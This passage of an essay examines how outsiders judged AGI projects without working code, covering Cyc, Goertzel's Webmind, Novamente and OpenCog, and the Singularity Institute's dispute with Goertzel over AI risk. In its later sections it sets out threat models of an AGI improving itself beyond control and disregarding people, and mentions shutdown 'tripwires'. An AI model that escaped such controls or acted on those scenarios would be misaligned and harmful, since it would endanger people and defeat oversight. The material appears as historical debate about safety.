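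Project Halo, in 2003, was closer to a controlled test. Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions in the sciences. It paid Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and a German firm, Ontoprise, to put about 70 pages of school chemistry into formal logic. The material came from the syllabus for Advanced Placement, an American exam that pupils take for university credit. Each system then had to answer questions its builders had not seen and justify its answers in terms a person could follow. The organisers reported that all three did about as well as the median human candidate.

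That result was good for hand-written logic in general but disappointing for Lenat's argument, because the other two teams had nothing like Cyc's store of common sense. If that store made a new subject much easier to master, Cycorp should have won clearly. However, the exam covered acids and reaction equations, and few school subjects are further from everyday common sense.

Outsiders had little else by which to judge Cyc. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to logic-based AI, wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had tested it but kept the results private. Around the same time, Cycorp took most of its technical documentation off the web.

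Liu concludes that the project failed and that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Liu writes as a critic, and much of Cycorp's work was confidential, so some successes may not appear in any archive. But if Cycorp could have shown its system teaching itself, it would have had a strong commercial reason to do so.

### What Cycorp sold

In 2005 Lenat said that Cycorp had earned its revenue since 1996 mainly by connecting organisations' databases so that one question could draw on all of them. About half the revenue had come from US government agencies and the rest from companies. He thought only about half of it paid for work that moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

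Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, an obituary of Lenat, names three customers: the CIA, which wanted to prevent terrorism; the bank Goldman Sachs, which wanted to detect insider trading; and the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group. The hospital's case is the best documented. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system would look for suitable study candidates and explain its choices.

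Lenat later gave figures for the hospital project that are the strongest evidence I have that broad knowledge is useful. Cycorp had to write about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. Lenat was the only source for these figures, and they don't show how many of the old assertions a smaller, purpose-built system would have needed. Still, he had predicted reuse on that scale in 1987.

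None of these customers was paying for a machine that learned by reading. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp's speaker called the company the last large expert-system business still operating.

### Was there a threshold?

Lenat changed his target as the count approached it. He had hoped to break even at 10 million facts in 1991. In 2001 he forecast 100 million by 2007, which he thought was about what a typical person knows. In 2015, with some 15 million assertions, he said the priming of the pump was 95% complete, and a year later he spoke to MIT Technology Review of "the doneness of Cyc". The count later reached about 30 million, but Cyc did not begin to teach itself.

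Lenat may have been right that there is a threshold but wrong about the number. Nobody can rule that out, because the true figure could always be higher than the current count. But the argument also implies that *r(K)* should climb steadily as *K* grows towards the threshold, so a system with 30 million assertions should need much less human help to read than it did with one million.

There is little evidence for such a climb. In 1994 Lenat's team reported that Cyc could analyse the grammar of about three-quarters of the sentences in typical USA Today news stories. In 2006 a Cycorp tool that gathered facts from text and checked them against Cyc produced correct sentences about half the time. Because these are different tests, the results show neither a decline nor reading taking over. In a 2023 paper with Marcus, Lenat wrote that staff still checked every assertion by hand before adding it.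 The faster rate of entry after 2001 may partly reflect a rising *r(K)*, but simpler assertions would also have sped up entry.

It seems more likely to me that there was no such threshold, and that the number of assertions was the wrong measure of progress. Turning an English sentence into logic is a skill, and Cyc could hold any number of true statements about dogs and metals without acquiring it. Lenat and Feigenbaum had also claimed that no system could reach the starting point by learning, so people would have to write the first part by hand. By 2023, other systems had learned from text without hand-written rules, and Lenat and Marcus accepted that these systems often understood English better than Cyc did.

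Whichever explanation is right, the count would have gone up, because Cycorp employed people to add assertions. A rising total was about as probable if the theory was false as if it was true (a likelihood ratio near 1), so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate. The curves in the 1987 paper suggest a better measure, the share of new assertions that Cyc acquired from reading with no human check. If staff were still checking every new assertion in 2023, that share was zero.

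### Lenat's defence

Lenat never accepted that language models had made Cyc unnecessary. He thought they recognised patterns without understanding them, and that they would fail in unfamiliar situations as the old expert systems had. Cyc could show every step of its reasoning, so a person could find and correct a faulty step.

In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model. The model would translate English into CycL, which Cyc had never done well enough, and suggest new assertions for Cyc to store. Cyc would check the model's answers against its stored knowledge and reject those that made no sense. The proposal is reasonable and could succeed even if there is no threshold. It also gives up the order of events that Lenat had defended since the 1980s, because the system that reads would come from outside Cyc instead of growing out of the hand-written knowledge.

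Others have defended Cyc for what it taught the field. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in the early years and later became a Google Fellow, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context and reasoning at scale, have touched most people's lives. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that a useful AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world. He calls Cyc a magnificent experiment, but says it showed the need for frameworks beyond logic.

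## Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog: a design partly built

In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), the American mathematician Ben Goertzel wrote that Lenat's team had been working on Cyc for "an awfully long time" and had little to show except a very big database. His own AI company, Webmind, had closed a week earlier. Goertzel has been trying to build AGI since the 1990s, first at Webmind and then through Novamente, OpenCog and OpenCog Hyperon. In 2010 he described the first three as work on a single design that he had been refining since about 1996.

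Lenat measured progress by counting assertions, whereas Goertzel has more often estimated what share of his design existed as working code, and how much money and time the rest would take. Such a share may be more informative than a count because it compares the work done with a plan for the whole machine, but it is useful only if the plan is right and stays roughly the same.

Goertzel bases his definition of AGI on a view of intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. He doesn't require a program to pass for a human in conversation.

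### Webmind and its investors

Webmind got its first money, enough for a few months, in early 1998 from the family of one of its six founders. An article in the Wall Street Journal then brought in wealthy readers as investors, and venture capital followed. A partner at the first venture firm pitched Webmind to his contacts as a "cocktail party investment", meaning that they would be rich if it succeeded and could otherwise say they had been in on an interesting swindle. Goertzel thought only a few of the early investors understood what he was doing.

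Their money was therefore weak evidence about the design, but it paid for a serious attempt. The company grew to about 130 people, and Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, says the AI team peaked at 50 scientists and engineers on four continents.

They worked from a theory that Goertzel set out in four academic books, in which a mind is a large population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. By his own account, he spent years trying to turn this into rigorous mathematics and failed. The theory described roughly how the parts of a mind should relate to one another, but not how to build them. He still thought it gave Webmind an advantage over Japan's Fifth Generation project, which he believed had failed because its engineering was not based on a theory of mind.

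The first version, written in Java, used a small set of agents. The team soon concluded from experiments that they would need billions, many of them specialised, so they divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. In 1999 Goertzel felt that real intelligence was very close. The growing complexity then strained the program so much that the company's Brazilian office had to rewrite its core from scratch. In late 2000, with nearly all of the planned code written, he again felt that they were almost there.

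By that point he could open any textbook on psychology or cognitive science and explain how the design accounted for each aspect of the mind. This is a useful check that the plan omits nothing obvious, but it is much weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, because an explanation fitted to a textbook afterwards can hardly turn out wrong.

In early 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first in which all the modules ran together across many machines. It was Webmind's greatest implementation success. But it had hundreds of interacting settings to tune, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it. The two faults made each other worse, because tuning takes many experiments and each one took too long. Webmind was designed to learn most of what it knew from people, but the teaching couldn't start.

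Webmind Inc. then ran out of money. An overseas media company withdrew from a promised investment after eight months of negotiation, and a later rescue also failed. In its notice of likely bankruptcy, Webmind Inc. said the engine had been "scheduled for completion in mid-2002". Goertzel estimated that with new funding the remaining team could finish a first version in 18 to 24 months. He expected this version to know what it was, hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience, and to be able to rewrite its own source code a couple of years later.

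He compared his team to engineers who had built the world's first rocket and had only the nosecone left to attach when the investors walked out because it didn't fly. The comparison shows how frustrating this must have been. But rocket engineers can measure a motor's thrust on a test stand before the rocket is complete, and Webmind had no equivalent measurement for intelligence.

### 750,000 lines or 5,000

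According to Goertzel, Webmind had over 750,000 lines of Java in early 2001, and one of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most critical parts of its thinking, which the team called the cognitive core, in about 5,000 lines of C.

The basic COCOMO formula for small teams gives about 2,500 person-months, or 209 person-years, for 750,000 lines of code. Fifty people could have worked only 150 person-years in the company's three funded years, so the formula overestimates the effort here, though not absurdly. It gives 13 person-months for 5,000 lines. An observer who judged by size would have concluded that the core of the project had almost vanished, at a time when Goertzel was more optimistic than he had been for months.

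He was probably right to see the small version as progress, since its speed might have made teaching possible. He also stressed that it had taken years of research to work out what the 5,000 lines should be. By his account, the code for thinking came to less than 1% of the total. Most of the Java was still useful, but it handled tasks common to many large programs, such as passing messages between machines and reading settings from files.

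None of this explains why he called the engine "¾ finished". He can't have based that figure on the line count, because the final number of lines was unknown and had just become much smaller.

### Several memories in one network

The later systems differed in many details but kept the idea of combining several kinds of memory. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk by Goertzel, lists the kinds he had in mind. Declarative memory holds facts, procedural memory holds skills, episodic memory holds past events, and sensory memory holds what the system perceives. Attentional and intentional memory keep track of what matters at the moment and what the system is trying to do.

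Each kind has its own way of learning. OpenCog uses probabilistic logic to draw uncertain conclusions from facts. It learns skills by generating small programs, keeping the ones that work best and varying them, in a process like evolution. It has separate methods for finding frequent patterns, directing attention and setting goals. All these methods work on one network of nodes and links, so each can use what the others learn.

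Goertzel calls the intended benefit "cognitive synergy". Suppose a game character runs on batteries and there is a battery on a high ledge. The character's goal system detects that power is low and makes getting the battery a priority. The character has seen another character build steps, and its reasoning system infers that standing higher would bring the battery within reach. The skill learner then has to find a sequence of actions that puts blocks in the right places.

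The skill learner can't do this alone because there are too many sequences of actions to try. In an invented example with eight stages and ten possible actions at each, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences. If reasoning can rule out seven of the ten actions at each stage, 3⁸, or 6,561, remain. Successful sequences can also help the reasoning system by giving it new facts to work with.

If this is right, OpenCog's methods should achieve far more together than separately, and a team could build several of them well and still see little general ability.

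### Objections to Novamente and Goertzel's answers

Goertzel's next system was Novamente, which he and former colleagues began in 2001. The name is Portuguese for "again" and also suggests "new mind". They funded it mostly by selling parts of it for narrow uses. Goertzel (2004), *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, is an email built around a draft of his book on the design. In it, he listed the main complaints from those early readers who thought some AGI design could work.

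Some thought the design was too complicated, with too many parts that could go wrong. Goertzel agreed that it was complicated, but said that every simpler design he knew of was plainly unworkable, and that the brain is complicated too. This is a fair answer to the charge of needless complexity, but it is less convincing on the risk of parts going wrong, because that had just happened at Webmind.

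Other critics thought Novamente's two main learning methods were not powerful enough. One was the Bayesian optimisation algorithm, which evolves candidate programs by learning which features the good ones share. The other was probabilistic term logic, an earlier form of OpenCog's reasoning system. Goertzel complained that the critics never specified what better algorithm was needed. He thought that if combining the two methods let the system learn programs with 500 to 1,000 elements, Novamente would "almost surely" need no other learning method. This was his most useful reply to any critic, because a small team could check it without building a whole mind.

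A third group wanted Goertzel to build in less and let the system learn more. He liked the idea but thought it infeasible with realistic time, memory and processing power. He underestimated how much a system with little built-in structure could learn. Computers became far more powerful, and systems that learned from huge amounts of text later came to understand English better than Cyc did. He may still be right that such systems aren't enough for AGI.

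The last complaint was that logic should emerge from simpler processes rather than be programmed in. Goertzel answered that his system used probabilities for low-level patterns as well as for explicit statements, and that, unlike Cyc, it didn't depend on hand-written knowledge. Only the rules of reasoning were built in, and he planned to make those adaptable too.

### Why he was confident

Goertzel made his strongest case for the design in 2010, when he had just finished a 900-page book about it with colleagues. He had studied the relevant fields, talked to many of the world's experts and asked himself whether this was wishful thinking. He argued that each part was very likely, by the standards of ordinary computer science, to work roughly as expected, and that the whole should reach human-level AGI if all the parts worked. He admitted that several research problems remained, each about the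 size of a doctoral thesis. Elsewhere he admitted that he had no mathematical proof.

Goertzel had good reasons to think that many components were sound, but much less evidence about the combination, which was supposed to produce the intelligence. If a design has 20 necessary parts and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The parts also have to work together at a usable speed, which they did not in version 0.5.

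### What 40% meant

Goertzel described the Webmind engine as three-quarters finished in 2001. In a talk from early 2007, he called Novamente "maybe 40 percent complete" (Goertzel, 2007). In 2010 he said the latest version of the design was 40% complete, "depending on how you measure it".

Novamente was a new program, and Goertzel had continued to revise the design, so the drop from 75% to 40% doesn't mean that the team lost ground. The team may also have made progress during the three more years at 40%. A research design grows as its builders discover what else it needs, so the total can rise as fast as the amount finished. This is normal and can even be a sign that they are learning, but it makes the percentage a poor guide to how much work is left.

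The share of a design that has been built is also a poor guide to ability. Goertzel himself wrote in 2010 that 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of a brain's function. Much of what each part does depends on the others, so the missing parts also limit the ones that exist. Suppose a design has ten parts and all of its useful behaviour comes from pairs of parts working together. The full design has 45 pairs, but a team that has built four parts has only six, or 13%. The team would have none of the useful behaviour if it needed all ten parts at once.

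His other reason was that the 40% already built was not the part AGI most needed. Apart from the basic infrastructure, his team had built mostly what Novamente's paying projects could use. Customers such as the US National Institutes of Health wanted tools for finding patterns in data or analysing language, and none of them would pay for a system that could reflect on itself. Webmind had faced the same commercial pressure. It sold a program that sorted documents into categories, built from pieces of the AI engine and other software, which customers could buy without expecting Webmind to build a thinking machine.

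Goertzel's explanation is plausible, and it also makes the percentage built a weaker indicator. If good and bad designs both show little general ability when 40% built, a funder looking at such a system can't tell whether its design is good. The percentage becomes informative only near the end, when most of the money has been spent.

### The price of an "AGI toddler"

In the same 2010 post, Goertzel worked out the cost of going faster. His goal was an "AGI toddler", a robot or game character that could respond sensibly to a request like "Build me something surprising out of blocks." People would then teach it and develop it further. The toddler would fall well short of an adult mind, but he thought the next steps might not take much longer.

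Goertzel wanted a staff of 30, made up of ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers, five people for robotics, five for the virtual world, two testers, a system administrator, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation. Adding himself, his long-time collaborator Cassio Pennachin and a business manager brought the total to 33.

33 people × $130,000 a year, including overheads = about $4.3 million a year

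Hardware and an office raised this to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought the same project would cost about $35 million in Silicon Valley, or as little as $10 million if most of the staff worked in cheaper countries. The project might take only three years, or as many as seven or eight.

This forecast is unusually clear because it specifies a team, a budget, a period and a result. Its total of 165 person-years is close to Lenat's 1987 estimate of 200 for Cyc, which turned out to be ten times too low. The planned team was also smaller than Webmind's at its peak. Goertzel could reply that Webmind had spent much of its time finding out what to build, while the new team would start with a mature design and working code. Whether that would have been enough depends on how hard the remaining research problems were, which he could not measure directly.

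### An "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel thought the obstacle was that funders had no good reason to believe him. Several rich people were interested and said they would pay if they were confident of success. But a local AI professor would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was more hopeful, but Goertzel thought it would lead investors to wait until about 2025 to start worrying about AGI. Few of them would read the 900-page book, which offered no conclusive argument anyway.

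So he hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI seriously, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight in 1957. It could bring money to OpenCog and other AGI projects, but he needed money to build it.

He had tried something similar on a small scale. In December 2004 the non-profit arm of Novamente appealed for $80,000 to complete its tenth milestone, M10, by the end of 2005. M10 was a version of Novamente that would control a character in a simulated world, where the character would handle objects and use language with other characters. The organisers expected M10 to help them raise much larger sums. In early 2007, over a year after the deadline, Goertzel said the work in a simulated world was "just getting started". The character walked awkwardly and was learning to play fetch, and the team had done little with language.

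A demonstration can be better evidence than a design document, because the builders have to make something work. But builders will prepare for a demonstration that has to win over funders, as DARPA's contractor did with the robot vehicle. A funder would want the character to face tasks that its builders hadn't seen, and M10 as announced included no such test.

### The forecasts and their conditions

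OpenCog began as an open-source project in 2008, using much of the Novamente design. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit where Goertzel held a research post, paid for some of the early work. Around then, he defended his forecasts in an online discussion, saying that as far as he could remember he had always made them conditional on adequate funding. The table lists the main forecasts up to 2011.

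| Made in | What he or his team expected | Funding condition | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Webmind's AI engine complete | The company's existing plan, before its investor withdrew | mid-2002 |
| April 2001 | A first version that converses and learns | New funding for the remaining team | October 2002 to April 2003 |
| December 2004 | M10, a character that acts and uses language in a simulated world | $80,000 | end of 2005 |
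| 2006, repeated in 2009 | A "positive Singularity", in which AI goes far beyond human ability with good results | "If we really tried" | 2016 |
| Early 2007 | AGI from Novamente | Enough funding, and everything going right | about 2012 |
| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI from computer science, without copying the brain | A concerted effort to fund the field | 2020 |
| About 2008 | Human-level AGI from the OpenCog design | $10 million a year would be ample, and $1.5 million might be enough | about 2011 to 2018 |
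| 2010 | An AGI toddler | $25 million over five years, or $10 million abroad | about 2015 |
| May 2011 | A game character that learns to build steps by imitation | The Hong Kong grant it already had | August 2011, or a month or two later |

Some of the conditions are much more precise than others. A prediction that depends on "if we really tried" is compatible with almost any result. The $80,000 for M10 and the $25 million for the toddler are specific enough that a funder could have tested those predictions by providing the money.

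In the online discussion, Goertzel estimated that human-level AGI would take three to ten years. He said the project would be about as worthwhile if he were wrong by a factor of five, but an error by a factor of ten would give him pause and he might turn to a different method. Even with his shortest estimate, a factor of ten means 30 years, so a fully funded project that started in 2008 wouldn't meet his standard for serious doubt until 2038. That may be reasonable for a researcher who thinks the goal is enormously valuable, but investors usually can't wait that long.

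### When money came

The first substantial money for OpenCog came from the Hong Kong government, and no Sputnik-like event prompted it. The money funded a project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University that began in October 2010. The government paid 90% and Novamente paid the other 10%, about $40,000, which implies a total of roughly $400,000. The budget covered six posts, four of them for AI.

OpenCog (2011), an interim report from that May, describes what the team wanted from a character in a world like the game Minecraft. The character would build things out of blocks to reach its goals and explain in simple English what it was doing. By August, it was supposed to watch another character build steps to reach something high up, then use the idea in a different situation. If there were no blocks, it should look for another way to get higher. The team wanted it to learn this through general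 methods, and pointed out that a trivial special-purpose program could produce the same behaviour.

Three months before that target date, the team had finished a new motivation system, a pattern finder, a simple planner and better links between OpenCog and the game. These implementation milestones are probably useful, but the report doesn't yet describe the character learning anything from another character.

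Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, covered half of Novamente's share with a donation made through another organisation, and OpenCog wrote the interim report for his foundation. According to the South China Morning Post's *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*, Epstein committed at least $113,000 to Goertzel's work between 2010 and 2015, which helped to secure at least HK$8.9 million (about $1.1 million) in government grants. The newspaper reports no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes. Goertzel told the newspaper that he had not known of any illegal activity and wished he had never associated with Epstein.

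Under the 90/10 arrangement, each private dollar could bring in nine public dollars, so the private backing and the government grant were not independent signs of confidence in the project.

A further grant in 2013 and 2014 supported work on robots. LittleSis' *Funder humanoid robots Hong Kong Innovation And Technology Fund*, an entry in a database of ties between people and organisations, describes a plan to use OpenCog to control two humanoid robots. According to a related entry, LittleSis' *Funded by Ben Goertzel*, the money paid six programmers, whereas Goertzel had asked for 33 people. Even the whole HK$8.9 million was only about 11% of his cheapest budget, $10 million, so the Hong Kong years don't test his 2010 forecast.

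In December 2017 SingularityNET, a company led by Goertzel, raised a much larger sum by selling $36 million of a digital token named AGI. The sale took 66 seconds, according to finews.asia's *Swiss Firm Breaks Crypto Record*. In a press release reproduced by FinSMEs (2017), the company claimed demand of $361 million, ten times what it accepted.

This was more than the $25 million Goertzel had wanted for the toddler, and slightly more than the Silicon Valley price. But SingularityNET had raised it to build an online marketplace where developers could buy and sell AI services. The company's accounts would show how much of it went to OpenCog. If about 70% of it had paid for the 2010 plan from the start of 2018, the toddler should have appeared by about the end of 2022, or by the end of 2025 on his slowest estimate.

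The sale is also weak evidence of what informed people thought of OpenCog. It came at the height of a cryptocurrency boom, when buyers could hope to resell their tokens at a profit whether or not anyone built AGI. Goertzel had described the late 1990s similarly, as a time when money flowed like water and investors bet on intuition. He raised his two largest sums at times when investors were unusually willing to take risks, and neither sum followed a demonstration like the one he thought he needed.

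### Starting again with Hyperon

OpenCog's next big step was another new program, which Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *OpenCog Hyperon* as a mostly from-scratch rewrite that kept similar principles and added new ideas. They believed the new design had the breadth and complexity to reach human-level AGI and go beyond it, and thought that language models, or systems centred on them, would not get there alone.

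Goertzel's rewrites usually had sound technical reasons, but they made earlier estimates of the percentage completed obsolete, because much of the existing code was no longer part of the plan. In a later announcement, the ASI Alliance, a group that Goertzel leads and that includes SingularityNET, reported very fast new versions of Hyperon's knowledge network and of its programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel called these major milestones and said there was "still work to be done". Slowness had held back Webmind's version 0.5, so the faster versions are real progress on an old problem, though they don't show that the system has begun to learn as a toddler would.

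His public emphasis has also changed somewhat. In 2010 he thought he had a recipe for AGI and lacked the money to follow it. In AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), he said that "research advances are still required" for human-level AGI, though major breakthroughs might come soon. He meant the whole field, and he had always accepted that his own design involved some research. Still, money is a more reliable way to hire programmers than to get discoveries made. In a recent interview, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, his date for AGI is 2029, the same as Kurzweil's, which he had once worried would make investors wait.

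### Can anyone still test "it lacked funding"?

Goertzel was right that, for most of the period from 2001 to 2017, his projects lacked the money he had asked for. Novamente had three full-time people in 2007, and OpenCog had about six in Hong Kong. Their failure to produce AGI is very weak evidence against the design, because even a good design would almost certainly have failed with so few people.

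Webmind is a harder case for Goertzel. It had the people, and he has called it well funded for a brief period. Twice he thought the team was nearly finished, only for a serious engineering problem to appear. Soon after it closed, he wrote that the team had no real way to speed up work on the thinking machine because it had to learn as it went. More money in 2001 would have bought time to work on version 0.5. But his account suggests that his estimates were too optimistic even with a full team, so a funder in 2010 should have expected the five-year plan to overrun as well.

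The 2010 forecast is now difficult to test in its original form. Someone could still hire 33 people and give them the old code and the book, but hardly anyone would want to, since Goertzel has moved to a new design. If the team failed, his defenders could say that Hyperon had fixed the problem. A success would also be hard to interpret, because the team would have better computers and AI tools than he had assumed.

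A funder could test Hyperon more fairly by agreeing on the terms with its builders in advance. The contract would fix the budget, the number of people working only on AGI, the date, and a set of tasks that the builders would not see. It would also define failure, so that the builders could not blame a lack of funding if the money had arrived on time.

Smaller tests of cognitive synergy would cost less, and six people could run one. Goertzel has argued that partial progress towards AGI is hard to test, but the benefit of combining two finished methods should show up long before the whole design exists. In 2011 a leading AI conference accepted a paper on combining OpenCog's reasoning with its program learning, so the parts for such a test existed. The developers could give a character the same unfamiliar building tasks, first with the two methods running separately and then with them running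 together. If the combination solved many more tasks with the same amount of computing, that would be evidence for cognitive synergy.

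## The Singularity Institute: theory before code

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence helped fund OpenCog's start in 2008, although its leading researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had by then decided that people should not write AGI code until they understood the problem much better. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, had co-founded the institute in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky took the institute's "AGI" to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, which is a higher bar than matching them.

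For most of its history the institute had a small budget and almost no software. It is the closest real case to the applicant with a theory, a few theorems and no program, so it shows how outsiders judge a group when there is little code to examine.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped planning to write code

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky drew up his own AI designs. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, so he thought that the sooner somebody built a very intelligent machine, the better. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of what he called Friendly AI, which is how to make sure such a machine does what is good for people. He still expected to start programming soon.

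Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that his plans changed in late 2002. He went back to his 1997 proposals and asked what they would have done if somebody had built them. He concluded that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone. He had never come close to having a working program, but he took no comfort from that because he had fully intended to write one.

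He had argued that the benefits justified the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now thought he could argue this only because he knew too little to see the mistake, since people who don't know how a mind works can't estimate how likely their design is to go wrong. So he decided not to go ahead until he positively knew it was safe. On this view, a half-built AGI with unknown goals isn't progress, and each further milestone brings its builders closer to disaster.

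The argument assumes that very few of the possible designs would be good for people, and that an AGI would become powerful before its builders could correct it. If both assumptions are true, waiting is right despite serious drawbacks. If builders can instead test a weak version and repair it, writing code is one way to gain the missing understanding.

Yudkowsky found that he lost a lot of respect by taking this position. He wrote that if you say "I'm not ready to write code", "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon". Other AGI researchers gave credit for code, and some for a start-up that would write code once it had funding. They had no category for somebody who wanted to build AGI, admitted not knowing how, and was trying to find out. The first reader to comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* wrote "show us the code" as a joke.

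### Understanding how to build AGI and how to make it safe

A team that knows how to build AGI can explain why its method should produce general ability. Knowing how to make AGI safe means being able to say what goals the machine will have and why it will keep them, even if it rewrites its own program. A team could understand either without the other. It might find a method that works but have no idea what the resulting machine will do, or it might prove theorems about how an ideal reasoner should treat its goals without knowing how to build one.

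Yudkowsky admitted that he lacked both kinds, and he wanted them before he wrote code. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought anybody who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer to solve than AGI would take to build, so a group that started with safety would be unlikely to finish first. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

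That reply is a good reason for one group not to race, but it doesn't help if other groups race anyway. Legg's point about missing things is harder for Yudkowsky to answer, because it implies that the theory itself will be worse if nobody builds anything.

Somebody could complete the theory of safe goals without bringing AGI any closer. The institute's results therefore never gave funders good evidence that AGI was near, and its lack of code was not evidence that its work on safety was going badly.

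### The dispute with Goertzel

Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about this for years on SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky set up for people interested in the far future of technology. In January 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that "if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die". He added that if he had not believed this, he would have been working for Goertzel.

Goertzel set out his side at length in 2010, after supporters of the institute had filled the comments on his blog with warnings that his work could kill everybody. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he could find no clear published argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard:

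- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could still drift into ignoring people.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
- If that happens to a machine whose builders had no proof of its safety, it will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

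He found the claim about random minds plausible and doubted the others. He argued that human values have changed a great deal over history, so they are probably quite robust. He thought runaway self-improvement was possible, but very unlikely before a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected machines to approach that level gradually.

Goertzel also doubted that anybody could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a program depends on assumptions about the physical computer that runs it, and physicists sometimes revise the laws of physics. Nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a mathematical goal, either. He wanted to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers and household robots, and study both their ethics and their intelligence. Researchers would develop a theory from the experiments, and humanity could then decide whether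 to continue or pause.

Unlike Yudkowsky's plan, his would give the theorists something to test their ideas on. But it relies on people being willing to stop if the experiments go badly, and in the same post he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. Novamente never came close to artificial general intelligence, so its history doesn't show which of them was right.

### "Nothing changes"

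It seems odd that the institute then backed OpenCog. The institute and Novamente both provided seed funding, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. He says OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute's support shrank after a change of leadership, and he later gave up the title.

Part of Yudkowsky's explanation was that some potential donors had said they would not support an organisation that developed no code. The institute backed OpenCog, and the result was, in his words, "nothing changes". Others had objected that he had no academic credentials. Goertzel, who has a doctorate, became Director of Research, and again nothing changed. Yudkowsky thought that only famous supporters had made a difference, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who gave money, and Ray Kurzweil, who joined the board.

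He gave no figures, and donors who asked for code may have wanted to see the institute's own design rather than somebody else's. But if he was right, these donors were not using code as evidence. They cited it as a reason to refuse, but based their decision on who else had already agreed to give. In that case, the institute's well-known supporters did not each count as independent evidence.

Around 2010, readers of the blog LessWrong asked Yudkowsky how the institute could employ Goertzel, who was trying to build an AGI without a safety theory. Yudkowsky replied that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". One reader asked how much of this was due to Goertzel's sane thinking and how much to his perceived impotence, and Yudkowsky answered, "Wholly perceived impotence." A funder would therefore have been wrong to take the institute's backing for OpenCog as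 a technical endorsement, since Yudkowsky considered Goertzel mostly harmless because he thought him unable to build an AGI.

### Karnofsky's search for evidence of competence

Karnofsky was then running GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence that they work. In May 2011 he discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters and a programmer who had helped create Skype. The edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), begins with the question of whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI safer. Tallinn said his knowledge of its research was limited. He thought the institute's most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem.

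Tallinn also wanted the institute to build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. This seemed to Karnofsky like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky suggested a test. If the institute's staff had unique insights into AGI, they ought to be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation, and sell it. The money and prestige would help them, and they would have to meet a standard set by others. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also be useful for something else.

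Selling by-products can also draw programmers away from AGI, as it had at Novamente and Cycorp. But Karnofsky wanted a way to judge the institute's people, and Tallinn offered as an alternative his own judgment, as a lifelong programmer, that they were very intelligent and knew the problems well, which nobody else could check.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the conversation. He worried less about the team than about its ideas. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened.

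A year later Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute. Much of his post disputes its views about AI, but a long part is only about whether the organisation looked capable of doing what it had set out to do. He found no qualifications or achievements that suited its staff to the task. They published little per person and seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, training in rational thinking, and books for the public. They also appeared to believe that they reasoned unusually well, and Karnofsky thought that people who reasoned that well should have achieved more. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget.

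The institute's famous associates did not persuade Karnofsky either. He could find no public statement in which Thiel or Kurzweil agreed with its specific views, and from watching them speak, he suspected that they disagreed.

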